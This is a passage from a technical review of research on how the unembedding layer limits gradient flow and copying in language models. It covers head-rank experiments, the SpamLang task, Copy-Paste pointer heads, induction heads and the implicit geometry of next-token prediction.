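A random unembedding would keep about as much of the gradient as the learned one. On average it keeps roughly √(d/V) of the gradient's length, which is 12% for 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, and 18% for 4,096 dimensions and 128,256 tokens. A better choice of directions could keep more. In Pythia-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70% of the gradient for a batch. But *Gradient Bottleneck*, the description of Godey and Artzi's released models, states that the learned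 unembedding behaves like a random projection and does not preserve the strongest directions.

The surviving part of the signal also depends on which token vectors resemble each other. In GPT-2 models reading "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", the signal for the target "May" also favoured other months, along with "Might", "Must" and "Maya". For "1907", it favoured nearby years and apparently unrelated fragments such as "metry". Godey and Artzi regard this as diluted feedback. It also lets the arrangement of the unembedding directly affect what the layers learn, because an update that moves the hidden state towards one token also raises the scores of tokens with similar vectors, whether or not they fit the context.

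In another test, they moved the logits of trained models by equal amounts, either against g or in the direction produced by a gradient step on the hidden states. Moving against g lowered the loss orders of magnitude more efficiently. However, no language model could meet that standard, because changing each context's logits independently would teach the model nothing about new contexts. The comparison also leaves out the unembedding's own update.

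### Narrower heads on the same network

To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of text. Each had six layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152. The models differed only in the unembedding, which was the product of two matrices with an inner dimension between 32 and 4,096. This dimension capped the unembedding's rank. The table gives the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests at the end of training, and a measure of error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

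| Head rank | Average accuracy (%) | LAMBADA error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 | 406.6 |
| 64 | 45.2 | 129.7 |
| 128 | 46.3 | 73.2 |
| 256 | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| 512 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 | 37.3 |

The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, 16 times faster than the rank-32 model did. Validation losses stayed clearly separated at every rank, but the gains shrank quickly as rank increased. About 95% of the improvement in accuracy came between ranks 32 and 1,024. Most large models are wider than 1,024, so the 16-fold speedup is weak evidence of what they would gain from a wider output.

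Godey and Artzi attribute any difference to the gradient bottleneck alone, because the layers are identical. But a head of rank 32 also restricts the predictions themselves, so a model with one would predict worse even if training worked perfectly. By the estimate based on Basri and Jacobs's argument, a random readout of this rank can put only about one chosen token ahead of the rest of the vocabulary.

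This forward limit looks less important at the widths of ordinary models. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) fitted logits of rank 2,560 to the next-token frequencies observed after a sample of contexts, with no network to constrain the fit. The fitted logits matched those frequencies far more closely than the largest trained models in the comparison, which had 2.8 billion parameters and a width of 2,560. A larger sample might be harder to fit, but if the result holds, something other than rank keeps those models from matching the data. It could be the layers, the amount of training or the backward path.

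### A language of one repeated symbol

Godey and Artzi designed a task, SpamLang, in which the forward limit should not matter. Each sequence is one randomly drawn symbol repeated 64 times, so the model only has to repeat what it has just read. Their Proposition A.4 shows that two dimensions are enough in principle. The models had 576, which makes the solution practical. With random output vectors and 131,072 symbols, a hidden state that points along the correct symbol's output vector gives that symbol a probability of 0.99 once the product of the hidden state's length and the output vector's length is about 17.

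The transformers had 30 layers and 106 million parameters, not counting their token matrices, and trained on 41 million tokens. They had no difficulty with small vocabularies at most learning rates. As the vocabulary grew, the models became more sensitive to high learning rates, and with the largest vocabularies they didn't converge properly at any learning rate in the tested range. They failed only partially, since they sometimes repeated a symbol for a few steps before losing it.

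Tying the embedding and unembedding had no strong effect. This is surprising because the direct path of a tied model favours the current token, which is always the right answer in SpamLang. If the token vectors have similar lengths, a tied model would rank the right symbol first even if its layers added nothing to the residual stream. So the tied models can't have failed for lack of an easy solution.

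### Restricting only the backward path

A low-rank head changes both the predictions a model can make and the gradient its layers receive. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated these two effects. In the backward-only condition, the model computed its logits with the full unembedding and updated that unembedding normally, but the gradient sent back to the hidden state passed through the unembedding's best low-rank approximation. Murugan rescaled that gradient to its normal size. A parallel set of models had low-rank heads, like those of Godey and Artzi.

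The smaller models predicted bytes, had a width of 32 and trained for 600 steps. The larger ones had 2.26 million parameters, six layers, a width of 96 and a vocabulary of 8,192, and trained for 1,200 steps. Murugan tuned the learning rate separately for each condition and ran five seeds. The table shows how much each change raised the validation loss.

| Model | Rank | Backward path only | Low-rank head | Ratio |
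|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, width 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 | 0.44 |
| Bytes, width 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 | 0.44 |
| Bytes, width 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 | 0.69 |
| Subwords, width 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 | 0.33 |

The low-rank head was worse in every paired comparison. In the larger model, the 95% confidence interval was 0.017 to 0.101 for the backward-only increase and 0.155 to 0.204 for the low-rank head. The backward-only result is less certain. Without the seed that Murugan used to tune learning rates, its interval is −0.005 to 0.111, which includes zero.

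These results show that the whole gap in Godey and Artzi's head-rank experiment cannot be attributed to the backward path, but they do not show that the backward path's share is small. In the byte models, restricting that path to an eighth of its directions did 69% as much damage as the low-rank head. Godey and Artzi's most extreme head kept 1/128 of the width, so the backward path could account for much of the 16-fold slowdown. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the two kinds of damage need not add up. The backward-only models also followed an inexact gradient for their predictions, whereas the low-rank models followed the exact gradient of a more limited function.

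Murugan's models are about a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's, but the subword model's gradient was compressed at least as severely as in some larger models. The subword model had 85 vocabulary tokens per hidden dimension, compared with 65 in the smallest GPT-2 and 12 in Godey and Artzi's widest head. Its training was very short, at 1.23 million tokens, and the balance between the two effects could change over a longer run.

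### What the missing part does

The part of g that does not reach the hidden state still trains the unembedding. In the toy example, that part contains the whole signal for "mat", so updating the unembedding moves the vector for "mat" from (0, 0) towards the current hidden state. Once that vector is nonzero, later gradients for "mat" can reach the layers.

Murugan tested how much this matters by updating the byte model's unembedding with only the surviving part of g, while the hidden state received its normal gradient. The average validation loss over three seeds rose from 2.262 to 2.887, the largest increase from any change in the byte-model experiments.

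The limits on what the restricted unembedding can learn help explain the size of the increase. Under plain gradient descent, every update to the restricted W_U is a combination of the columns it already has. Training can therefore apply one linear map to all the token vectors, but it can't move them independently. In the toy model, "mat" would stay at (0, 0). The layers could usually have absorbed such a shared map, so the restriction amounts to freezing the output vectors at their random starting positions. This description is only approximate for Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately.

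The byte model has 256 outputs in 32 dimensions, whereas Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network has fewer answers than dimensions. A random arrangement of the byte model's outputs therefore excludes most patterns of logits. Murugan's result suggests that learning a suitable arrangement matters a great deal here. It also makes "destroyed" a poor word for the missing part of the gradient, because ordinary training depends on that part.

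### How many examples SpamLang provides

Godey and Artzi note that even with 131,072 symbols, each symbol occurs about 300 times in training. Murugan objects that these are not 300 separate examples. Each sequence repeats a single symbol 64 times, so a symbol appears in only about five sequences.

Murugan tested whether repetition within a sequence helps, using a model with an embedding and one linear layer. The model had to learn a fixed shuffled mapping from each symbol to another, so it couldn't just copy its input. With four sequences per symbol, the loss was 4.4455 whether the sequences had 1 position or 64. Murugan then held the total at 128 positions per symbol. Accuracy was 100% with 128 sequences of length 1 and 26.6% with two sequences of length 64.

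Godey and Artzi kept the number of training steps fixed, so a larger vocabulary meant both more compression and fewer sequences per symbol. The table shows the compression and the sequences per symbol alongside what their models generated from a single seed symbol.

| Symbols | Symbols per dimension | Sequences per symbol | Continuation of the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 28 | 39 | Correct |
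| 32,768 | 57 | 20 | Partly correct |
| 65,536 | 114 | 10 | Mostly wrong |
| 131,072 | 228 | 5 | Mostly wrong |

Either explanation predicts this pattern. A shortage of examples would hurt an untied model because its embedding and unembedding start out unrelated, and no single matrix of 576 dimensions can match 131,072 random input vectors to as many random output vectors. The model has to learn much of the match symbol by symbol, but at the largest size, each symbol's input vector gets a gradient in only about 5 of the 5,000 steps.

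Tied models start with each symbol's input and output vectors already matched, so five sequences per symbol should be enough if training finds the general rule of repeating the input. This makes their failure harder to explain by a shortage of examples. Murugan's control does not cover this case, because its shuffled mapping removes that rule. The shortage is a serious confound but may not be the whole explanation. Training the 131,072-symbol model eight times as long would give each symbol 39 sequences, as in the successful 16,384-symbol run. If the model still failed, the shortage of examples could not be the main cause.

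### More outputs, and other routes back

Murugan also enlarged the byte model's output layer from 256 to 4,096 classes without changing the data. The added classes were never the correct answer. At width 32, the loss was 2.259 with 256 classes and 2.264 with 4,096, a difference well within the noise. In a single run at width 64, the losses were 2.234 and 2.232, respectively.

This rules out the idea that a large number of outputs is harmful in itself. However, it is a weak test of Godey and Artzi's theory, because their lower bound on the rank of the gradient counts only tokens that occur as continuations, so classes that never occur add nothing to the count. The model also soon learns to give such classes almost no probability, which shrinks their entries in g. A natural vocabulary of 4,096 tokens would be a harder case, because each token would need its own predictions. Murugan acknowledges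 that the two cases are not equivalent.

If the missing part of the gradient contained useful information for the layers, another route might deliver it. Murugan tried several routes, including a fixed random matrix, a matrix that tracked the strongest recent gradient directions, extra connections to earlier layers, and a route learned from fresh data. None reliably beat ordinary training with a well-tuned learning rate. Godey and Artzi tried pushing the unembedding towards orthogonality, penalizing misalignment between the actual and ideal logit updates, and sending errors back through random weights. All three slowed training.

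Godey and Artzi conclude that the output layer needs a new design. The same failures would also occur if the missing signal were not useful to the layers, and Murugan leans toward this explanation. Murugan also tested whether the surviving fraction of the gradient helps predict a run's final loss. Across 37 experimental conditions, it reduced the prediction error by 8.2%, but the interval ran from a 23.0% reduction to a 3.4% increase, which is too wide to support either view.

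### Expressible but not learned

A solution exists for SpamLang at its largest vocabulary, but training did not find it within 5,000 steps. The cause is disputed. If gradient compression is responsible, the unembedding limits what training can find, and more data of the same kind may help little. If the cause is the small number of sequences, the unembedding is not the obstacle and a longer run should succeed.

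The head-rank experiment is harder to classify because a narrower head both puts some predictions out of reach and weakens the training signal. Its advantage is its scale, since it shows that in a 2-billion-parameter model the combined effect is large when the rank is low and becomes small as the rank approaches the width of the network.

Murugan's backward-only models come closest to isolating a failure of training. They can express exactly the same functions as ordinary models of their size, yet they ended with a higher loss. A weaker signal through the output layer can therefore stop training from reaching an available solution, at least in short runs. But Murugan removed directions that ordinary training would have kept. The gradient bottleneck claim requires that ordinary models would benefit from additional directions, and the harm from removing existing ones does not show that they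 would.

Repeating the backward-only test in Godey and Artzi's 2-billion-parameter network would combine the strengths of the two studies. The head would keep its full rank of 4,096 while the rank of the backward path varied from 32 to 4,096. If the loss stopped improving well before 4,096, a still wider path would be unlikely to help. If it kept falling steadily up to 4,096, the natural limit would look much more harmful. Both studies measured only losses and test scores and didn't examine attention heads or neurons, so they don't show whether a model with a narrower backward path learns a different algorithm or the same one more slowly.

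No independent group appears to have repeated either the head-rank or the backward-only experiment. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) extended SpamLang to 512,000 symbols with a 135-million-parameter model. The ordinary version reached 34% accuracy at that vocabulary size, while a version with a second output path for copying solved the task at every vocabulary size.

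## A second output path for copying, and the attention heads it replaces

The model that solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size has an extra output layer, the Copy-Paste head, which can point to an earlier position in the text and output the token there. An ordinary transformer copies with attention heads inside its layers, and the copied token then passes through the unembedding like any other prediction. Godey and Artzi found that models trained with the extra output develop fewer of these copying attention heads, so changing the output changed the circuit the layers learned. They attribute the benefits mainly to better gradient flow, but that is harder to establish.

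### How an ordinary transformer copies

Suppose each name is one token, and a text that mentions "Ada Lovelace" later reaches "Ada" again. Elhage and colleagues found that two attention heads in different layers together predict "Lovelace". The first, a previous-token head, stores information at each position about the token just before it, so the position of "Lovelace" holds a record of "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head matches that record and attends to "Lovelace". In the simplified model of *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), the induction head's output matrix then maps the information from that position to the output vector of "Lovelace". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines copying by the result of this last step, a higher logit for the attended token.

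The last step makes copying depend on how the output vectors are arranged. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Kadlec and colleagues in which attention falls equally on "January" and "March", and the blended vector may be closest to "February". Suppose the output vectors are (0.87, 0.5) for "January", (0.87, −0.5) for "March" and (1, 0) for "February", all of length 1. The average of the first two is (0.87, 0), which gives a logit of about 0.75 for both "January" and "March" but 0.87 for "February", even if "February" isn't in the text.

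### Pointing to a position

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly avoided this problem in 2015 with pointer networks, which use attention weights directly as output probabilities. A pointer network can output only what its input contains, so Merity and colleagues combined a pointer with an ordinary softmax in a recurrent language model. Pointers later fell out of favor because self-attention can retrieve any earlier token, which seemed to make them redundant.

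The Copy-Paste head revives the idea for transformers. From the final hidden state h_t at the current position t, it computes a query q_t = W_Q h_t, and from the final hidden state at each position τ up to t, a key k_τ = W_K h_τ. A softmax over positions gives the attention weights:

α_t(τ) = exp(k_τ · q_t / √d) / Σ exp(k_σ · q_t / √d), summed over positions σ from 1 to t.

The copy probability of a token v adds up the weights of all the positions where v occurs:

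p_copy(v) = Σ α_t(τ), summed over positions τ that hold v.

Two numbers control how much the model copies. The unembedding gets one extra vector, for a marker that is never a correct answer, and the marker's softmax probability is the copy gate c_t. The pointer also gets one extra learned key, the sink, which competes with the real positions for attention. Its share, s_t, lets the pointer hand the prediction back when nothing in the text is worth copying. The final probability is

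p(v) = (1 − λ_t) p_vocab(v) + λ_t p_copy(v), with λ_t = c_t (1 − s_t),

where p_vocab is the ordinary softmax over the vocabulary.

Suppose that at the second "Ada", the pointer gives "Lovelace" a probability of 0.9 and the ordinary output gives it 0.1. If c_t is 0.5 and s_t is 0.2, then λ_t is 0.4, and the combined probability of "Lovelace" is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42.

The pointer selects a token by its position, so the token's output vector doesn't affect p_copy. If "king" and "woman" both occur in the text, the pointer can give each half the probability, even if their output vectors form a parallelogram with those of other words. But the pointer replaces only part of the induction circuit. For it to find "Lovelace", the key for that token must encode that "Ada" came just before, and only the layers can supply that information.

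### Fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi counted induction heads in models of 1.7 billion parameters, each with 768 attention heads. They showed each model a string of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A head's induction score was its average attention from each token in the repeat to the token that came after that token's first occurrence. They counted heads scoring above 0.3 as induction heads. On sequences of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the models with a Copy-Paste head had 4.

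The models with fewer induction heads copied better. Of these, the ones with full attention predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats per token, worse than the 10.8 it would get by treating all tokens as equally likely.

Broadly, both kinds of model look for an earlier match and repeat what followed it, but the steps inside their layers differ. An induction head has to write the copied token's identity into the residual stream in a form the unembedding can read, while a pointer only needs matching hidden states.

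Competition between the two routes could explain the lower count without any reference to gradient compression. Apart from a term that adjusts the gate, the mixture multiplies the usual gradient for the vocabulary logits by

r = (1 − λ_t) p_vocab(y) / p(y),

where y is the correct token. In the "Lovelace" example, r is 0.06/0.42, or one seventh. Once the pointer predicts a repeated token well, the ordinary output gets little training on that token, and the layers have little reason to build a second copying mechanism.

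An experiment with an unchanged readout supports this explanation. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model but left out the loss at the 31.7% of positions where an earlier matching pair of tokens revealed the next token. Only one attention head ever scored above 0.8 on a similar induction test, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 93.5% for a control that left out the same number of positions at random. Removing the incentive to copy is therefore enough to prevent most induction heads from forming. Şahin's model became worse at copying, whereas the Copy-Paste models had another way to copy.

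The count also measures only where heads attend, and a head can attend to the right token without promoting it. Of the ten heads with the highest scores in Şahin's model, six lowered the correct token's logit. The test uses random tokens, so it detects only verbatim copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified a separate set of heads that copy whole words by meaning and contribute to tasks such as translation. It is unknown whether a Copy-Paste head reduces the number of these heads.

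### Better copying through the ordinary output

Language models can also benefit from an added copying mechanism that has no output path of its own and still relies on the unembedding. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes fixed attention heads that find earlier matches of the last one, two or three tokens and attend to the token that followed. Adding these heads to a 340-million-parameter transformer lowered its perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82.

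In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found a case where dependence on the unembedding may matter. They trained small tied transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B", then replaced the symbols with tokens the models had never seen in training. Their "copy attention" takes a weighted average of earlier tokens' embeddings and adds it to the residual stream just before the final normalization. With 9,600 training symbols, copy attention let the model handle one unseen symbol. When every symbol was unseen, the model failed no matter how many symbols it had trained on.

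The vectors of the unseen tokens had collapsed to nearly the same point. Lazić and colleagues prove that a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two unseen tokens' output vectors by at most

1 − η(κ − r²p),

where η is the learning rate, κ the strength of weight decay, r a limit on the length of the hidden state, and p the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. Once the model has learned that these tokens never occur, p is close to zero and weight decay draws the vectors together. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but they observed the same collapse with AdamW.

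Even models without copy attention could generalize to unseen symbols when all the token vectors were frozen at their random starting values, which kept them distinct. The arrangement of the token vectors therefore affected whether the learned procedure carried over to new symbols. Because the embedding and unembedding matrices were tied, the experiment cannot separate the vectors' effect at the input from their effect at the output. A pointer would remove the confusion between symbols at the output, but it could still choose the wrong position if two symbols had almost the same input vector.

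### Gains in pretraining

Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of educational web text, where about 60% of tokens appear in the preceding 4,000. All the models used the same weights for the embedding and unembedding. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Copy-Paste head adds 0.5% more parameters and about 3% more computation. Full-attention models with the head reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster, and models whose layers attend only to the last 256 tokens reached it twice as fast. Average accuracy on seven standard tests rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The largest gains, 2.5 to 4 points, were on LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage.

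For the models with a short window, much of the benefit comes from access to text their layers cannot reach. When these models were tested on finding a number hidden in filler text, the head raised their accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4%. Full-attention models can already reach every position, so this access does not explain their gains.

The table compares output designs at 135 million parameters. Godey and Artzi adapted the two partition designs from *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, the 2023 paper that retells the "king" and "woman" example.

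| Output design | Perplexity, full attention | Perplexity, 256-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 16.34 | 16.88 |
| Context partition: separate scores for tokens in the text, using their output vectors | 16.25 | 16.71 |
| Pointer partition: an added score for tokens in the text, using earlier hidden states | 16.19 | 16.54 |
| Pointer with a separate gate | 15.94 | 16.20 |
| Pointer and vocabulary in one softmax | 15.88 | 16.09 |
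| Copy-Paste head | 15.85 | 16.02 |

Results varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 between random seeds, so the gain over the ordinary softmax is reliable. The last three designs scored similarly, which suggests that the exact form of the gate matters little.

### Why a pointer solves SpamLang

Godey and Artzi present the Copy-Paste model's success on SpamLang as evidence that the new head relieves the gradient bottleneck. But the formulas show that the task is trivial for a pointer.

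Every position in a SpamLang sequence holds the same symbol, so all of the pointer's weights count towards the correct symbol. They sum to 1, so p_copy gives that symbol a probability of 1 before any training, for any vocabulary size. The model only has to learn to open the gate and ignore the sink. Even if the gate starts at about 1/V, where V is the number of symbols, copying contributes roughly half of the correct symbol's initial probability, so training starts to open the gate at the first step. Opening the gate helps in the same way for every symbol, so the model learns to do it from every sequence.

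The result therefore does not answer Murugan's objection that there are too few independent examples per symbol, because a pointer needs no examples of any particular symbol. It also provides little evidence about gradient flow. Shifting attention from one position to another cannot change the prediction, so the position scores receive a training signal only through the sink. Like the test with the hidden number, the success shows that Godey and Artzi gave the model a new route for copying.

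### Testing the gradient explanation

According to Godey and Artzi, the pointer sends a less compressed signal back to the layers because it scores t positions instead of V tokens. In their measurements, the gradient lost over 99% of its length at the unembedding, while the pointer kept up to 85% at early positions. A higher percentage does not by itself mean more useful information, because the two percentages describe vectors of very different sizes. At position 50, the pointer has only 50 position scores and the sink, so its feedback to the current hidden state can span at most 51 directions. The unembedding's feedback can span all 576 in the smallest model. However, the pointer's directions change with the text, and its keys carry a further signal back to earlier positions.

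Two controls test the explanation more directly. In the first, the pointer still contributed to predictions and its own weights still learned, but its gradient could not reach the model's layers. In the second, the models predicted bytes, so the unembedding had only 257 outputs for 576 dimensions and did not compress anything. Each control used the 135-million-parameter design with full attention and one seed.

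| Model | Change in loss from adding the head | Average λ_t |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, normal training | −0.031 nats per token | 0.091 |
| Tokens, pointer gradient stopped | −0.008 nats per token | 0.036 |
| Bytes, normal training | +0.001 nats per byte | 0.11 |

Stopping the gradient removed about three quarters of the gain, so most of the benefit depends on how the pointer trains the layers. Godey and Artzi predicted this, but there is also a simpler possible explanation. The pointer needs keys that record the preceding token, and layers trained only for the ordinary output may not keep that information in their final hidden states. With the gradient stopped, the layers can't learn to keep it for the pointer. The model learned to copy less instead, and the gate fell from 0.18 early in training to 0.046.

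The byte-level control is stronger evidence, because the model used its pointer at least as much as the token-level model did and still gained nothing. A token is about four bytes, so an equal gain would have been about 0.008 nats per byte, which the experiment should have detected. But besides removing the compression, switching to bytes removes the limit on which probabilities the unembedding can express, and it leaves no rare outputs, which pointers were meant to help with. The 2,048 positions also cover only about a quarter as much text, so there is less to copy from.

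The pointer partition's result in the comparison of output designs counts against the gradient explanation. The partition computes its added score from earlier hidden states, so its gradient also bypasses the unembedding. With full attention, it lowered perplexity by only 0.15, compared with 0.49 for the Copy-Paste head, so an uncompressed path back to the layers does not seem to be enough to produce the larger gain. However, the partition also averages all earlier occurrences of a token and starts with very small weights, and either could have limited its gain.

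Godey and Artzi also found lower loss on tokens for which the copy gate was nearly closed, and they take this as a sign of better-trained layers. Layers that no longer have to copy might also have more capacity for other predictions. In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, which left the output layer unchanged, the model with less incentive to copy had lower loss on tokens that copying could not predict. But that model's training concentrated on such tokens, so the comparison is at most weak evidence.

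Applying Murugan's backward-only restriction to the byte models could separate these explanations. It would compress the gradient that returns through the unembedding without changing the text, the outputs or the range of possible predictions. If the Copy-Paste head began to help as the compression increased, gradient flow would be the likely reason. If the head still didn't help, its success with tokens would more likely come from easier copying.

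## How next-token statistics arrange unembedding vectors and hidden states

In ordinary training, with no Copy-Paste head or frozen vectors, the unembedding vectors and hidden states adapt together to the same text. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) analysed a language model with no layers between its input and its hidden states, to see how much of the arrangement of these vectors and states the text alone can explain.

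### A model with free hidden states

Suppose the training text contains m distinct contexts. In the free-context model, each context j has its own hidden state h_j, which training can place anywhere, as if the layers could compute any vector. These vectors form the columns of a matrix H, and the logits for all contexts are L = W_U H. Training minimizes

cross-entropy(L) + (λ/2)(|W_U|² + |H|²),

where λ is the strength of weight decay and |·|² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

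Weight decay on both W_U and H favours a low-rank logit matrix L. L can be written as a sum of patterns, each the product of a vector of token scores and a vector of context scores. When both vectors are scaled to unit norm, the pattern's strength is its singular value σ. W_U contributes a factor a and H a factor b, with ab = σ. The penalty (a² + b²)/2 has a minimum of σ, reached when a and b both equal √σ. These minimum penalties add up to the nuclear norm of L, which Tan and colleagues used in their argument about modular addition.

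A penalty directly on the logits would be σ²/2 for a pattern of strength σ. This is negligible for weak patterns, so training would keep many of them. The nuclear norm penalizes each unit of strength equally, even in weak patterns, so training drops any pattern that lowers the loss by less than λ per unit of strength.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, the logits grow without limit as λ approaches zero, but their proportions converge. The limiting table has the smallest nuclear norm of all tables that, for each context, give equal logits to the tokens that followed it at least once in the training text and logits at least 1 lower to all other tokens. How often a token followed a context doesn't affect this limit.

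We can build a table that always meets these conditions by entering 1 where a token can follow a context and 0 where it cannot, then subtracting each column's average. Zhao and colleagues prove that this centred table is the exact solution in symmetric cases and give a test that can confirm it in others. In the remaining cases they treat it as an approximation, which their experiments support.

### Three contexts and four tokens

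Suppose "dog" and "cat" can follow "She fed the" and "She stroked the", while "dog" and "oak" can follow "The bark of the". "Fern" follows none of them. Each column of the original table has an average of ½, so the centred table is:

| Token | "She fed the" | "She stroked the" | "The bark of the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| "cat" | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| "oak" | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| "fern" | −½ | −½ | −½ |

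This table passes the test, so it is the exact solution. It is the sum of two patterns. One contrasts the animals with the plants, and has strength √2 because two contexts share it. The other contrasts "dog" and "oak" with "cat" and "fern", and has strength 1. Dividing each strength equally between the two matrices gives these vectors, up to rotation:

- "dog" (0.59, 0.5), "cat" (0.59, −0.5), "oak" (−0.59, 0.5) and "fern" (−0.59, −0.5)
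- (0.84, 0) for both "She fed the" and "She stroked the", and (0, 1) for "The bark of the".

"Dog" shares two contexts with "cat" and one with "oak", and the cosines between their vectors are 0.17 and −0.17.

The four token vectors form a parallelogram, like "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" in the softmax bottleneck example, because no context in this data allows "dog" and "fern" but excludes the other two. Such a context would add a third pattern perpendicular to the first two, and the token vectors would no longer lie in a plane. So with enough dimensions, training removes the parallelogram wherever the text contains such contexts.

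### Contexts with the same continuations

"She fed the" and "She stroked the" have identical columns, so their hidden states coincide. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse. In the limit, contexts with the same set of possible next tokens have hidden states that point in the same direction, even if the tokens' frequencies differ.

The model can still get those frequencies right. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are equally likely after "She fed the", but "dog" is nine times as likely as "cat" after "She stroked the". In the second context, the logit for "dog" must be higher than the logit for "cat" by ln 9, or about 2.2, and this difference stays the same as the vectors grow. The two hidden states have to be about 15 degrees apart when the possible tokens lead the others by 10 logits, but only 1.5 degrees apart when the lead is 100 logits.

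Zhao and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers. They trained one with four layers, 128 dimensions and a vocabulary of 104 words on about 400 distinct five-word contexts from children's stories, until its loss was within roughly 0.0001 of the minimum. The similarities among its hidden states and among its output vectors closely matched the predictions. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar hidden states, because similar words can follow them.

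A follow-up paper, *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025), shows that with a squared-error loss and small starting weights, each pattern appears at a time inversely proportional to its strength. In the worked table, the contrast between animals and plants would appear first, and the weaker pattern would take 1.4 times as long. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences like "The organism that grows roots is …" behaved similarly. It distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

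In richer text, single patterns seldom had a clear meaning, but grouping words by their signs on the five to seven strongest patterns produced recognizable categories, including past-tense verbs and proper names. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found meaningful groups in GPT-2. The table for GPT-2's training text was too large to factor, so they took the patterns from the model's unembedding instead. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that the unembedding has meaningful structure, but it doesn't test whether the table explains that structure.

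### What the free hidden states leave out

A real network has to compute H from its input, and this can change the geometry it learns, as it does in modular addition. Each pair of numbers is a context with one possible next token. Randomly renaming the answers wouldn't change the form of the table, so the free-context model predicts a simplex either way, as in neural collapse. Nanda and colleagues' network instead learned five circles that follow the order of the numbers. The table doesn't contain that order, so it has to come from the layers, which use the same weights for every pair.

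The penalty also differs. With one context per answer and a probability of 0.99, the nuclear norm of the logits is about 1,040 for the simplex and 1,500 for the five circles. In the earlier comparison, the circles had the lower penalty because weight decay acted on the weights that produce the hidden states, and the input features for those weights were already supplied.

The theorem also requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, and ordinary language models have fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that a narrower model with d dimensions keeps only the d strongest patterns. A preliminary experiment with squared error and synthetic data supports this.

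Long contexts also rarely recur. Most occur only once in a large corpus, so the table of next-token statistics lists only the one token that followed. Reaching the limit would then mean memorizing the text, and collapse would group contexts by whichever token happened to follow them. Zhao and colleagues kept contexts to five or six tokens and vocabularies to at most 128, and they acknowledge that current large models do not reach this regime. The theory is therefore a good guide to what the training objective favours, but it is less reliable for predicting where a large model ends up.

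### Choosing an inner product

The angles in the worked example depend on weight decay acting equally on both matrices. Without equal weight decay, angles in an untied model depend on the choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues' inverse-covariance measure is one way to choose them, and is an example of what they call a causal inner product.

They define a concept as something about the output that can change on its own, such as male to female. Its direction is the one shared by differences like u_queen − u_king and u_woman − u_man. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is any inner product that makes the directions of all such concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues then assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary.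 This leaves a family of candidates, from which they use the simplest:

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ C⁻¹ y,

where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. It amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the vectors until they have equal variance in every direction, and then taking ordinary inner products.

Yao and colleagues explain why converting an unembedding direction into a steering vector requires choosing an inner product. The direction is used to measure hidden states, whereas the steering vector is added to them, and a change of coordinates transforms the two differently. Under Park and colleagues' choice of inner product, the direction x becomes the steering vector C⁻¹x.

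For 26 of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 7B, the difference between a word pair's unembedding vectors aligned with the average difference for the concept's other pairs much better than differences between random words did. Most concept directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, though those of related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. Adding the male-to-female steering vector to the hidden state after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and barely changed the relative probability of "King" and "king".

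### What whitening removes

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extended the method to categories such as animals and mammals, and tested it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with categories that should have behaved differently. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposing directions. Categories of random objects gave the same result, as did an untrained, random unembedding. The post explains that random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of about 1/√d (0.016 when d is 4,096), and that whitening pushes vectors towards this condition.

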